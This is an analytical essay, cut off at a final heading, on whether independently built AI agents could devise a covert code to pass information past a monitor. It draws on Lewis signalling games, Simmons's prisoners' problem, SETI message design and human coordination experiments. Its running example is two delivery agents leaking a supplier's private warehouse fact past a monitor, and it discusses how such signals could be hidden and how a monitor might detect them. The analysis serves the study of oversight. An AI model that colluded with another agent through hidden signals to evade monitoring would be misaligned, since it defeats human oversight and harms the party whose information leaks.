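# Could independently built AI systems establish a shared covert protocol from scratch?

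## The problem of agreeing on a code without already sharing one

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works by reading and writing messages and operating other software. Agents from different companies increasingly work side by side. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of programming software in which agents running on several developers' models write code together. Much of what such agents send each other is ordinary text, which the people responsible for them can read.

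Suppose that one agent arranges deliveries for a supplier, and another, built by a different company, places orders for a customer. They exchange messages about dates and quantities. The supplier's agent has found out which of four warehouses will run short next month. The customer's agent could use that fact, but the supplier would rather keep it private. A monitor (a person or program) reads the messages and may block or alter them. If the agents had a code, a shared mapping from meanings to signals, the supplier's agent could pass the fact on inside a message about something else. But they start from scratch, meaning that nobody gave them a code, a key or any other arrangement beforehand. The question is whether they could still come to share a code.

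Signalling takes two willing parties, so the analysis below assumes that both systems do better when the fact is communicated. Why they would try to communicate it is a separate question.

### Why agreement seems to need a language

If one party proposes a code to another, the proposal has to be in a language both already understand. Philosophers met this difficulty when they asked how human language could rest on convention. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1921 that we can hardly imagine "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" meeting to agree on what to call a cow (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention*, 2007). W. V. Quine doubted that language rests on convention at all, since people would have needed some conventions of language to make the first agreement.

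Engineers avoid this circularity by bringing in a third party. Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, give the example of a printer driver, which lets a computer and a printer work together because someone who understands both wrote it. They then ask what happens when no such person exists, and model that case as a human and an extraterrestrial with no common background.

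The two delivery agents are much better off than that, because both read English. But the monitor reads English too, so an open proposal ("let this phrase stand for the first warehouse") would reveal the scheme. The agents would have to make the proposal covertly, which would require the covert code they are trying to set up.

Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), answered Quine by showing how a convention can arise without an agreement. On Lewis's first, rough definition, a regularity in behaviour is a convention when everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it provided that the others do. The people involved must also want to coordinate and have more than one way to do so. For example, two people rowing a boat fall into a rhythm without discussing it. Closer to the present subject is Lewis's example of a few firms that want to keep their prices in line but dare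 not say so, because an explicit agreement would be an illegal conspiracy. One firm starts to change its price first, the others follow, and after a while they have a tacit understanding.

The circularity can therefore be overcome, because a shared practice can grow out of behaviour, even where outsiders would punish an open agreement. But the firms can see one another's prices, they get another chance every business day, and each knows that the others are playing the same game. The delivery agents may have none of these advantages. Lewis's fuller definition also requires common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the relevant facts, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several critics who think this is too demanding. Even under a weaker requirement, the customer's agent would need some reason to think that the supplier's agent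 was signalling at all.

### The signalling game

Lewis also supplied the standard model of the problem, now known as the Lewis signalling game. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and picks one of several signals. A receiver sees only the signal and picks an act. Each state has exactly one right act. If the receiver picks it, both players get the same reward, and otherwise both get nothing. Sending a signal doesn't reduce the reward, and the signals have no meaning of their own.

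Take four equally likely states (the four warehouses), four signals and four acts. A code that never confuses two states must give each state its own signal. The first state can have any of four signals, the second any of the remaining three, and so on, which makes

4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24

one-to-one codes. Every one of them works perfectly if both players use it, and nothing in the game favours one over another. A receiver who ignores the signals and guesses is right 25% of the time.

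Suppose each player independently chooses one of the 24 codes at random. They pick the same code one time in 24, or about 4%. Their average success is again 25%, because two random one-to-one codes agree, on average, about one state in four. Out of every 24 equally likely pairings, 9 agree on no state, 8 agree on one, 6 agree on two, and 1 agrees on all four. (Agreement on exactly three is impossible, since the last state would then have only one signal left.) Two strangers with private codes therefore do no better on average than if they guessed. In the quarter of pairings that agree on two states, they would succeed half the time, which might look to both of them like a code that nearly works.

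Larger codes make this worse. Eight states allow 40,320 one-to-one codes, and the success rate by chance falls to 12.5%.

The game also has what game theorists call a pooling equilibrium, in which the sender gives the same signal whatever the state and the receiver does the same act whatever the signal. The signal conveys nothing, yet neither player can do better by changing alone. A sender who starts to vary the signal gains nothing because the receiver ignores it, and a receiver who starts to pay attention learns nothing because the signal is always the same. Two agents doing ordinary work, whose messages contain no hidden meaning, are in roughly this position. To leave it, they need to change together, or one has to keep signalling for a while without benefit until the other responds. Whether simple learning rules lead players out of this equilibrium, and how long that takes, depends on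 the rule and the number of states.

Current language models have trouble even with two states. Hayler and colleagues gave them a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a lamp that the other player sees. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The first player can instead give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, which leaves the pair with a safe 5. A lit lamp could mean "cat" or "dog" equally well. In one episode Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, wrote in its reasoning that neither choice had an inherent advantage, then used the lit lamp for "cat". OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in the other role, called "dog" the natural reading. Neither could have known which code the other would use, because they had no earlier rounds to learn from.

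### Five tasks

In one respect the signalling game makes the problem look too easy. Both players know that they are in it, and they know which four things count as signals. Agents who start from ordinary messages have more to do. They have to

1. notice that something in a message is a signal;
2. find its units, meaning which features count and where one signal ends and the next begins;
3. attach meanings to the units;
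4. confirm that both parties have attached the same meanings;
5. keep the monitor from noticing any of this.

The 24 codes concern only the third task. Noticing a signal comes before it and may well be harder, because a message about deliveries has hundreds of features that could vary for no reason, such as word choice, order, length, punctuation and timing. There is little direct evidence. Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, found that hidden signalling was weaker between model families than within one. They saw no success in a few informal attempts where the receiver wasn't told there might be a signal.

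Even very general theories assume some agreement about what the units are. Juba and Sudan assume that their human and their extraterrestrial take turns and that each knows when the other has finished, though they admit in a footnote that this is already open to question between planets. A message system does give agents turns, but it doesn't mark where a signal begins and ends within a turn.

Two parties can wrongly conclude that they understand each other. Juba and Sudan illustrate this with two speakers who use "left" and "right" with opposite meanings, along with "clockwise" and "counter-clockwise" and every other such pair. They could talk at length without discovering the error, because each would find the conversation perfectly sensible. Juba and Sudan's remedy is to give the listener a goal and a way to check progress towards it. The listener tries one interpretation after another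 and discards those whose answers fail the check, which takes time exponential in the length of the shortest interpretation that works. For the delivery agents, the equivalent would be feedback on whether the last exchange succeeded. The pair could learn from the customer's agent moving its orders away from the right warehouse if the supplier's agent can see the change, but would learn very little if the orders are invisible to the sender or change for many other reasons.

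The fifth task conflicts with the first because whatever makes a signal stand out to the receiver also tends to make it stand out to the monitor. A sender can make a signal easier to notice by making it regular and conspicuous, but a suspicious reader would look for those properties.

### Open, opaque and covert codes

Much writing about AI systems inventing languages fails to distinguish three kinds of code that a monitor would treat quite differently. With an open code, anyone can see that it is a code and look up what it means, as with a compact notation whose definitions are in the same log. With an opaque code, an outsider can see that it is a code but cannot read it. The messages of a covert code look ordinary, so an outsider has no particular reason to try to decode them. A covert protocol is a covert code plus rules for when and where to signal and how to confirm receipt.

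Encryption shows how different an opaque message is from a covert one. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a mathematical treatment of hiding the existence of a message, discusses the one-time pad, a cipher that turns text into what looks like random bits. Nobody without the key can read the result, and nobody could detect it if the permitted traffic already consisted of random bits. Real traffic seldom does, and Cachin remarks that "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption". A monitor can block an opaque message without understanding it, but to block a covert one it must first find a difference from normal traffic, which is largely a statistical question.

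By this definition, some results about "covert" languages are about opaque ones. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had one model describe an image so that another could pick it out of ten, and told the sender to devise a language that an outsider could not follow. The senders produced strings of invented words and symbols. No reader would mistake these for ordinary prose, so we can learn little about concealment from the experiment, but it does provide evidence on whether two models can arrive at the same meanings separately.

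### How closely the two models are related

How much two models already share depends a great deal on which models they are. The closest case is two copies of one model, which have identical parameters but are processing different conversations. Next come same-lineage models, which developers have made by further training one base model in different ways. These can come from different companies, since two firms may build their products on the same downloadable model. Independently built models share the least, because different developers trained them separately, though perhaps on overlapping data.

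Carmeli and colleagues compared pairing a model with a copy of itself and pairing it with independently built models, all from around 2024. The figures below are for GPT-4o (OpenAI) describing flags to three receivers: a copy of itself, Qwen2-VL (Alibaba) and Pixtral (Mistral). Random guessing would score 10%.

| Receiver | Has the sender's dictionary | Invents its own dictionary | Reads the message as plain language |
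|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 71% | 53% |
| Qwen2-VL | 94% | 43% | 27% |
| Pixtral | 88% | 22% | 12% |

With the dictionary, the receivers score nearly the same, so the weaker scores in the middle column come mostly from the missing code rather than from trouble recognizing the images. Without it, the copy does far better than the other two receivers. However, the right-hand column shows that a GPT-4o reader that had not been told a special language was in use still found more than half the flags, so a good part of the 71% needed no shared code. On everyday photographs, the copy scored 60% with its own dictionary, and the other two scored 15% each, barely above chance.

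Copies of the same model can also fail to coordinate. In the cat-and-dog game, Gemini 3 Pro coordinated well with itself because it always used the lit lamp for "cat". But GPT-5.2 did worse when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was another instance of the same model. It then took down the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise switched the lamp on regardless of which animal it saw. This is the pooling case again, in which the signal carries no information. GPT-5.2 behaved as if a copy would share its code, although it had no stable code.

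### The prisoners' problem

The usual picture of covert communication under a monitor is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons set out in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells can exchange messages only through trustees who work for the warden. The warden allows this because he hopes to deceive one of them with a forged message, but he insists on reading everything. The prisoners accept because they need to plan an escape. They must hide the plan in messages that look innocent, and they must be able to tell real messages from forgeries. The problem arose from systems for verifying a nuclear test ban, where the host country insists on inspecting every outgoing message.

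The supplier's and customer's agents are in a situation much like that of the prisoners, with a monitor as the warden, but Simmons's prisoners had prepared beforehand. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), the receiver recognises a genuine message by information that the two sides arranged in advance, and the sender privately gives the receiver a secret number before sending any hidden message. Cachin makes the same assumption in general form. The warden may know everything about the method except a secret key, which reaches both prisoners over a channel that he cannot read. Cachin's receiver even knows whether the sender is currently hiding anything.

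Such an arrangement takes care of noticing, units and meanings before the first message, and leaves concealment as the main difficulty. Results that depend on it don't apply to agents who start from scratch. These agents must do all five tasks, and they lack the shared key that was the prisoners' one advantage over the warden. Without a key, the receiver can do better than the monitor only through feedback that the monitor doesn't see, or through common ground, meaning knowledge and expectations that both agents have and can assume in each other. Copies of one model may have a lot of common ground, but a monitor can often run a copy too. Independently built models have whatever common ground their separate training happened to produce.

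## How messages to extraterrestrials are designed to be understood

People who design messages for other civilisations have even less to work with than the two delivery agents. They share no language with the reader, cannot point at anything, and would wait more than eight years for a reply from even the nearest star. The message therefore has to include the lessons needed to read it. The designers avoid one of the five tasks, because they have no monitor to hide from. *Towards a Cosmic Language* (Freudenthal, 1980) contrasts such messages with diplomatic and military codes, whose makers try to keep anyone without the key from reading them. Freudenthal, a Dutch mathematician, wanted a text that any listener could work out. He published the resulting language, Lincos (short for *lingua cosmica*), in 1960, and several later designs build on it.

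### Getting noticed

To receive a message, a listener must first tune to the right frequency. In *Searching for Interstellar Communications*, Cocconi and Morrison (1959) asked which radio frequency a distant civilisation would use to contact newcomers. Searching the whole radio band for a weak signal would be slow. But neutral hydrogen emits strongly at 1,420 megahertz (a wavelength of 21 centimetres), and they argued that every observer in the universe must know this emission line. Astronomers anywhere would probably build sensitive receivers for it early on. Senders could expect this and choose that frequency, and listeners could predict their choice. The frequency is therefore a focal point, an option that stands out enough for parties who cannot confer to choose it independently.

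Cocconi and Morrison proposed searching about 300 kilohertz to either side of the hydrogen line, because the motion of the planets shifts the signal. In the plane of the galaxy, where hydrogen itself emits strongly, they expected a sender to move to the edge of the line. Heller (2018), in *Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media*, lists alternatives, including a 1971 proposal for the whole range between the hydrogen line and a hydroxyl line at 1,667 megahertz, and a 1973 proposal to derive frequencies from physical constants. For a test message, Heller chose 452 megahertz because its wavelength is π times that of the hydrogen line. Each choice has a good reason behind it, and every plausible alternative weakens a focal point, although a listener who can cover several frequencies doesn't have to choose one.

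This kind of reasoning requires the two sides to share fairly little. *Optical SETI at ESO in the 2040s* (2025) says they need a common interest in exploring the cosmos by astronomical observation. It compares the two civilisations to partners in a card game, who cooperate without exchanging messages because they know the same rules and goals.

The signal then has to look artificial. Cocconi and Morrison suggested a sequence of small prime numbers of pulses, or simple sums, because they knew of nothing in nature that would produce them. More recently, Brooks, Janin and colleagues (2025) used fireflies as a model to argue that a signal need not be complicated, or understood by an observer, to be recognised. It may be enough that the signal contrasts with its natural background in a way that looks like the product of selection. A third party could therefore notice a signal without understanding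 it.

### Showing where units begin and end

Freudenthal separated words and sentences with pauses, and used longer pauses for stronger breaks. He thought these needed no explanation: "Pauses are self-explanatory."

Another method uses the length of the message as the clue. In 1974 the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico transmitted 1,679 binary digits, which is the product of the primes 23 and 73. According to Supercluster, the astronomer Frank Drake expected a reader to work out the dimensions of a picture from these factors. A reader who suspects a grid has only two real candidates, 23 columns by 73 rows or the reverse. A message one digit longer would have allowed 40 widths, because 1,680 has 40 divisors. The picture appears when the grid is 23 columns wide. *The Arecibo message of November, 1974* (1975) lists the message's contents, including a counting scheme, five atoms important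 to life, the structure of DNA, a human figure and the solar system.

A reader can also recover the units from the statistics of the text alone. In a test described in *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009), Busch wrote a message in a symbolic language and Reddick tried to read it. Reddick saw that two strings occurred far more often than any others and in almost equal numbers. The second often came directly before the first, but never directly after it. She correctly concluded that they were opening and closing brackets.

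Software can do something similar for pictures. Science News describes a program that tries different grids and scores each for order, partly by how much a compression algorithm can shrink the result. The researchers tested it on an enlarged version of the Arecibo message. Because the program doesn't require any information about what the picture shows, it could be as useful for monitoring AI systems for covert messages as it is for astronomy.

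### Teaching numbers, then everything else

A radio message can exhibit only properties that the signal itself has, such as number, order, duration and frequency. Lincos starts with number.

Freudenthal first considers sending four dots, an unknown word POF, two dots, an unknown word RIK, and six dots. This looks like 4 + 2 = 6. But POF could also mean "equals" and RIK "subtracted from", which would give "4 equals 2 subtracted from 6". More sums of the same kind wouldn't show which reading is right, because *a* = *c* − *b* whenever *a* + *b* = *c*. The swapped "left" and "right" in the example from Juba and Sudan are ambiguous in much the same way.

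Freudenthal's solution is to introduce one unknown word at a time. He sends "4 dots RIK 4 dots" and many statements like it to teach that RIK means "equals", and only then uses RIK to teach the word for "plus". But each of those statements would also be true if RIK meant "is no greater than" or "divides". To rule these meanings out, the reader has to assume that the sender would have included a case like "3 RIK 6" if either were intended. Contrasting examples narrow the choice. Lincos has separate words for "greater than" and "less than", and Busch's message sets statements with "equals" beside statements with "does not equal".

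The next steps follow the same pattern:

1. Dots give way to binary numerals, through a list that equates each number of dots with its numeral.
2. Variables come from a series such as 3 + 7 = 7 + 3, 3 + 11 = 11 + 3, 3 + 8 = 8 + 3, which ends with 3 + *A* = *A* + 3.
3. The word for "implies" stands between pairs of formulas in which the second always follows from the first.
4. For time, the message contains a long dash, a new word and a number. Over several examples the number is always proportional to the length of the dash, so the reader can infer the word for "second" and how long a second lasts.

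A dash in the signal cannot show human behaviour, so Freudenthal writes short plays in which characters set each other arithmetic problems and judge the answers. *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?*, Bassi's survey of Lincos, reproduces one in which the problem is 4*x* = 10. The answers 10/4 and 1/4 both receive the word "Mal", and 5/2 receives "Ben". Since 10/4 is correct but not simplified, the reader can learn that the two words mean "bad" and "good" rather than "false" and "true". The chapter on behaviour also introduces knowing, wishing, promising and playing games. The next chapter, on space and motion, derives distance from the delay in a message between two characters, and a precise unit of length from the wavelengths of hydrogen.

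Building a vocabulary this way is very slow. Freudenthal estimated that introducing about two hundred words, not counting mathematical and logical terms, would take several hundred pages.

### Pictures, characters and programs

Later designers tried to make the lessons shorter or more resistant to signal damage. Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas, two scientists in Canada, based the Cosmic Call messages on Lincos but drew each character as a small picture in bits. The messages introduce numerals first and then scientific facts. *Oops!* (K.E.M., 1999) reports that the first message had 23 pages and that a Ukrainian observatory sent it three times towards four Sun-like stars. It also reports that Dutil and Dumas designed the code to stay readable if the signal degraded on the way. They made a mistake in the message that can no longer be corrected for recipients, who would be at least 51 light years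 away.

In *Algorithmic Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, McConnell (2004) proposed extending a mathematical language into a programming language. Paul Fitzpatrick's CosmicOS, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a worked-out example. Its four basic symbols are 0, 1, an opening bracket and a closing bracket. The message assigns numbers to operations and defines them as it goes. A reader who works out the basic operations can build an interpreter and run the rest of the message as a program.

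This partly makes up for the missing feedback, because a program responds to its user at once, however far away its author is. Alexander Ollongren's revision of Lincos uses a formal logic in which a reader can prove statements. BBC Science Focus' *Alien contact* explains that this also lets the reader check an interpretation without sending a question to Earth. Such checks can show that a reading is consistent, but a mistaken reading that is consistent, such as one that swaps left and right, could still pass.

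Efficiency and readability also conflict in messages that contain programs. In a later essay, McConnell notes that compressed data looks like random numbers to anyone who doesn't know the compression method. The solution is to begin with an uncompressed primer that teaches a small programming language, then write the decompression program in that language. Such a message can look like noise later on, but only after a part full of obvious patterns.

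### What happened when people tried to read them

Drake ran an early trial before the Arecibo transmission. After a 1961 conference at Green Bank, West Virginia, he sent the other participants 551 binary digits (19 × 29) and asked what they meant. BBC Science Focus reports that of the nine recipients, only Barney Oliver of Hewlett-Packard replied. He sent back his own bit string, which formed a picture of a martini glass with an olive in it. Oliver had found the grid but had not worked out even the number scheme. Several Nobel laureates also failed, and one physicist mistook the digits for the quantum numbers of electrons in an iron atom. Drake then placed the message in a magazine for amateur codebreakers, and an electrical engineer in Brooklyn deciphered most of it.

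The test by Busch and Reddick went much better. The message held about 75 kilobits of content, repeated three times on average. Reddick received it with the first 10–20% missing, as if she had tuned in late, and about 2% of the rest lost. Working mostly with pencil and paper, she took about twelve hours to read it all, including a description of the Sun, the planets and the Earth's atmosphere. She found the step from mathematics to physics the hardest. Five undergraduates each spent up to an hour on the same message. Three found the brackets, and two of those also found "equals", "does not equal" and the notation for whole numbers.

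On 26 April 2016 Heller tried a much larger audience, posting 1,902,341 binary digits on social media with six questions about the imaginary senders. The number of digits is 7 × 359 × 757, so they can be arranged as seven pages of 359 by 757 pixels. The first page is a frame, the second shows the numbers from 0 to 756 in binary, and the third lists prime numbers. The remaining four are pictures, each with two numbers above it. The first number gives a length as a multiple of a tiny unit derived from physical constants. For the first picture, this length is the wavelength on which the message supposedly arrived. Readers already knew that wavelength, so they could work out the unit and apply it to the other pictures. For example, they could calculate that the alien in one picture is 2.45 metres tall.

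The first solutions arrived the next day, and by 3 June Heller had 66 correct ones. About half the solvers worked fully independently, and the others used online discussions. The success rate is unknown because nobody counted the people who tried and gave up.

A Sign in Space, a project by the artist Daniela de Paulis, came closer to the uncertainty of a real signal. On 24 May 2023, a spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a message that de Paulis and two colleagues had tried to make as unhuman as they could. Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* describes how volunteers, who knew exactly when the signal would arrive, took about a week to extract an 8.2-kilobyte image from 4.8 gigabytes of radio data. The image showed five clusters of specks. By early August, a community of more than 4,700 people had around thirty ideas but no solution. Some saw a star map, others saw molecules,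 and one engineer saw a number system that counted from one to five. In June 2024, an American father and daughter, Ken and Keli Chaffin, found that the specks could be turned into a picture of five amino acids, but what the senders wanted to say with it remained open.

The Mars image was 8.2 kilobytes (about 66 kilobits), slightly smaller than Busch's message. One reader got through Busch's message in twelve hours, while thousands of volunteers needed a year for the image. The comparison is rough, but I think Busch's graded lessons explain most of the difference, since the Mars image had none that its readers could recognise.

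All these readers knew they were looking at a message. In 1988 the artist Joe Davis set up the Arecibo message in a library at MIT as 1,679 bottles, using full bottles for 1 and empty bottles for 0. Centauri Dreams reports that, as far as Davis knows, nobody decoded it, though visitors argued about whether it was art. This is only an anecdote, but it is consistent with the suspicion that noticing a signal can be harder than reading one.

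### The humanlike reader

Freudenthal says that Lincos is for beings whose minds resemble ours. Juba and Sudan see this assumption as the "catch", since "humanlike" covers everything the scheme needs but doesn't state. They note in particular that the examples have to make the intended concept obvious, and that the reader has to connect that concept with the new symbol rather than with something else in the message. Nobody can say in general how many examples that takes. Juba and Sudan would like a rigorous analysis of Lincos but admit that they can't provide one. Bassi adds that the reader must grasp whole numbers intuitively, take pauses as separators, and handle context and implication much as humans do.

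Pictures require even more assumptions about the recipient. The US Department of Defense's *Communications Extraterrestrial Intelligence* simply assumes that all higher forms of life have sight or an equivalent. *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2011) objects that a society of blind extraterrestrials could not retrieve the information from a picture, however advanced its technology.

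Busch and Reddick avoid pictures and assume only the knowledge needed to build a radio telescope, which anyone who receives the message must have. Heller thinks that symbols alone might teach a grammar without connecting it to any objects, and therefore combines them with pictures. I think a recipient with a radio telescope would probably share our physics and arithmetic, but might not share the habits of guessing needed to work out that "RIK" means "equals" in "4 RIK 4". Tests on people can't show whether it would. Heller concedes that a truly blind test is impossible on Earth, because no two human cultures have developed modern astronomy independently.

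### Codes that change as they are used

In all these designs, a word keeps its meaning once the reader has learned it, but a 2026 proposal drops this assumption. In the University of Oxford's *What extraterrestrial and AI communication could share in common*, a doctoral student describes "self-modifying communication", in which messages change the rules for interpreting later messages. In one hypothetical version, a repeated word tells the receiver to predict what the sender was about to say. Both sides then update a joint model, which they use for the next prediction. The conversation could be coherent to them but might look like noise to everyone else. The student draws a parallel with AI systems that have long memories, which an auditor who assumes fixed meanings could misread. The article offers no evidence that any current system communicates this way.

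Such a code is fragile because after one error, the receiver decodes everything that follows from the wrong state. A fixed code with redundancy tolerates errors much better. Reddick missed the beginning of Busch's message and could still read it. The decoded text gives *e* as 2.78183 instead of 2.71828, but it also gives the correct value of *e* squared, so a careful reader could catch the error.

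Self-modification also does little for parties who start from scratch, because they must already share a model and a rule for updating it. It could make an existing code harder for a latecomer to follow, but it doesn't explain how two strangers would establish the first code. The student also notes that AI agents in simulations tend to settle on stable conventions, which may be what reliable communication requires.

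### What carries over to AI systems

Two language models from different companies share far more than physics, since both have learned English, arithmetic, common file formats and a great deal about how people explain things. A message between them doesn't need dots to establish what "two" means. The objection about humanlike readers is also weaker for them because they learned from human writing.

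Some of the method would still be useful to the delivery agents. A sender who changes one thing at a time, and ties it to something both sides can observe, leaves the receiver fewer possible codes to choose from. Lincos uses the length of a dash for this, and Heller's message uses the wavelength. The agents might use a fact about stock or orders that both can look up.

A covert protocol can't be as conspicuous as a message to extraterrestrials. Prime numbers, repeated blocks, frequent brackets and long runs of similar examples would stand out in messages about deliveries, and a monitor could look for them using existing methods. *SETI in 2022* (2024) summarises one by Matessa and colleagues that examines a message's structure first, then its characters, patterns and ratios.

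A volunteer quoted by Scientific American distinguishes decoding, where the message contains its own key, from decryption, where only the intended recipient has the key. Messages to extraterrestrials all contain their own key. If an AI system put a complete set of lessons into its messages, even subtly, the monitor could learn from them too. To stay covert, the lessons would have to depend on feedback or common ground that the monitor lacks.

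Unlike designers of interstellar messages, the agents can get an answer in seconds. Freudenthal had to rely on long runs of examples because no reader could write back in time to ask what a word meant. Two agents that can see the results of each exchange could send much less and correct their mistakes.

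## How people invent a communication system in the laboratory

People who can see the result of each exchange often build a code within an hour or two, if they know where to look for signals. The evidence comes from experimental semiotics, in which researchers give strangers a joint task and a medium where no existing language works. Galantucci, Garrod and Roberts (2012) point out that people build codes even in media that nobody had used for communication before. The experiments differ in how many of the five tasks the researchers had already done for the players, and this explains much of the difference in who succeeded.

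### Players who already have a channel

*An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems* (Galantucci, 2005) describes a game in which two players at different sites each moved a figure around four connected virtual rooms, each marked with a different icon. Every round began with the figures in separate rooms, and the pair won if the figures ended up in the same room after each player had changed rooms at most once. Each player could see only the room their own figure was in. A pair that guessed would win half the rounds, but a win added only two points and a loss took away four, so guessing soon used up their score.

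The players could communicate only by using a stylus on a small pad. Their marks appeared on both players' screens, drifted steadily down and quickly faded. The stylus controlled only the marks' horizontal position, so holding it still produced a vertical line, and trying to write a letter or draw a picture produced an unrecognisable squiggle.

Nine of the ten pairs reached the target score, in 76 minutes on average. One of the nine needed repeated prompting from the experimenter. A player in that pair thought the game depended on luck, ignored the pad for most of the first hour, and later suspected the partner of working for the experimenters and losing on purpose. In a test afterwards, the other eight successful pairs gained an average of 22.5 points in five minutes with the pad and lost 16.5 without it, so their success depended on the signals.

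Most pairs learned the signals by using them. A player would see an unfamiliar signal, move somewhere more or less at random, and happen to find the partner there. The player could then try the same signal and see whether the partner came to that room. Four pairs instead stopped playing and toured the rooms together, choosing a signal in each one. Since both figures were in the same room, the signal probably referred to that room, and a player could narrow the meaning further by bumping against the icon on the floor. These four pairs took 32 minutes on average, compared with 99 for the four that learned through use without prompting. The comparison is only suggestive, because there were few pairs and they chose their own methods. It fits the lesson from interstellar messages that a new signal is easier to learn when it is tied to something both sides can observe.

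The experimenters stopped the tenth pair's game after more than 160 minutes, mainly because one player was becoming frustrated. The main problem was that one player used the same signal sometimes for the room they were in and sometimes for the room they were about to enter, apparently without realising it. When the partner adopted the signals, the first player misread them, then ignored the partner's many attempts to settle what they meant. The pair had a channel and recognisable signals, but never confirmed that they both gave the signals the same meanings.

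The successful pairs developed quite different codes. Three numbered the rooms, four drew a feature of the icons, and two used the position of a mark on the screen to show a position on the map. Even two pairs that both drew one to four lines counted the rooms in different orders. One went anticlockwise from the top right, and the other went row by row from the top left. If players from these two pairs had met, they would have agreed on the bottom two rooms and swapped the top two. Four rooms can be numbered in 24 ways, and two such codes can partly match like this by chance.

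A first code made later ones easier to build. The eight unprompted pairs all went on to solve a game with nine rooms, in 26.5 minutes on average. Part of the improvement came from the game itself, because players could do fairly well at it without signals. Two of the eight pairs failed at a harder game with sixteen rooms.

### When signals cost something

In *The emergence of simple languages in an experimental coordination game*, Selten and Warglien (2007) gave their players even more help, because the signals were letters that everyone could recognise. Each member of a pair assigned a string of letters to every figure on a list. The figures differed in shape, in the mark inside them and sometimes in colour. In each round the computer picked a sender and a figure, and transmitted the sender's string for that figure. If the receiver had assigned the same string to it, the round succeeded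 and each player earned ten units of play money. The sender paid two or three units per letter whether or not the round succeeded.

After a failure, the receiver learned which figure the sender had meant, and the sender learned which string the receiver would have used for it. Even with this feedback, only 28 of 57 pairs had a common code after 60 rounds. When players had at most three letters to choose from instead of six, 5 of 19 pairs had one. That difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Selten and Warglien's explanation is that a small set of letters forces people to use letter order to convey meaning, and people find such codes hard to devise.

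Being too accommodating set pairs back a lot. If one player calls the circle R, the other calls it S, and each then adopts the other's letter, they still disagree. Pairs did better when one player made most of the changes and the other kept a steady code. They also earned more with short, cheap codes. The game didn't assign a leader, so one had to emerge during play. The delivery agents start with a more natural division of roles, because the supplier's agent has the fact to convey and the customer's agent can adapt.

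Most of the common codes assigned strings to figures arbitrarily. This worked well when the same few figures kept coming back, as the four warehouses would. In one version, however, players faced 36 new figures that each appeared only once. Five of the 17 pairs had developed a code with a fixed letter for each shape, mark and colour, and they earned 635 units on average. The other twelve averaged 211. Two agents would need some system of this kind to discuss new topics.

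*David Lewis in the Lab* (Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments in which small groups played the Lewis signalling game itself. Participants quickly developed conventions in the simplest version, but were less likely to do so when there were more than two states or when some states came up more often than others.

### Showing that a movement is a signal

All these players knew where to look for a signal. In The Psychologist, Thom Scott-Phillips gives the example of someone tilting a coffee cup to ask for more. The tilt has to show both what the person wants and that it is a request, not just a way of holding the cup. In person, a glance can show this. Scott-Phillips wanted to know whether people could do this without such cues.

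Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009), in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, built a game with no separate communication channel. Each player controls a stick figure in a box of four squares. The computer randomly colours each square red, blue, green or yellow, but the two boxes always share at least one colour. Both players can see both figures move, but each sees only the colours in their own box. They succeed if they finish on the same colour, and the game then reveals all the squares. A pair's final score is its longest run of successes, so an occasional lucky guess helps little. Players can communicate only by moving, but they also have to move to reach the square they want.

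Twelve pairs played for about 40 minutes, or 207 rounds on average. Seven pairs worked out a way to communicate, and their longest runs were between 14 and 83. Although all the players already spoke a language fluently, the other five pairs reported no communication, and their longest runs were between 3 and 7.

Five of the successful pairs took much the same route:

1. Both players came to favour one colour, often red, and went straight to it whenever they had it.
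2. A player who had no red did something pointless, such as moving back and forth or circling the box. The player meant roughly "no red".
3. The other player noticed, and chose a different colour even though red was available.
4. After some trial and error, the pair settled on a second colour for such rounds, for example blue.
5. Since the pointless movement now always went with blue, it came to mean "blue".
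6. The players added movements for the last two colours, and could answer one suggestion with another.

The first step, going to red by default, achieves little by itself and isn't communication. Both boxes contain red in slightly under half the rounds, so a pair that always went to red would typically have a longest run of six or seven successful rounds in 200, about the same as the best of the failing pairs. But the habit leads each player to expect the other to go straight to red, so a detour then needs an explanation.

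To test this, the researchers ran another twelve pairs with one unannounced change. After a pair scored on a colour, that colour would not be available to both of them in the next round. Every code from the first group would still have worked, but always going to red was no longer a good strategy. Only two of the twelve pairs succeeded.

The researchers also checked all 24 pairs for attempts to signal, identified by a repeated movement in two successive rounds, and found them in 17. In the six of these pairs with an established default colour, the partner always recognised the signal. In the eleven without one, only three partners did. In the other eight pairs, one player was apparently trying to communicate and the other never realised it. The numbers are small, and some of the movements may have been aimless, but this is the most direct evidence here that noticing a signal is a separate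 obstacle from interpreting it.

In each of the three pairs that succeeded without a default, one very persistent player invented a complete code alone, such as a different number of moves for each colour, and kept using it until the partner worked it out. This is one of the two ways out of the pooling equilibrium, in which signals carry no information.

Pairs who began answering each other early in the session also finished with higher scores. Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie take this as evidence that dialogue completes a code. Some of the correlation would arise anyway, because a pair that finishes its code early has more rounds left to build a long run of successes. But their reasoning is sound, because a player who suggests blue can't know whether the partner has blue until the partner responds.

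### Detours that carry a message

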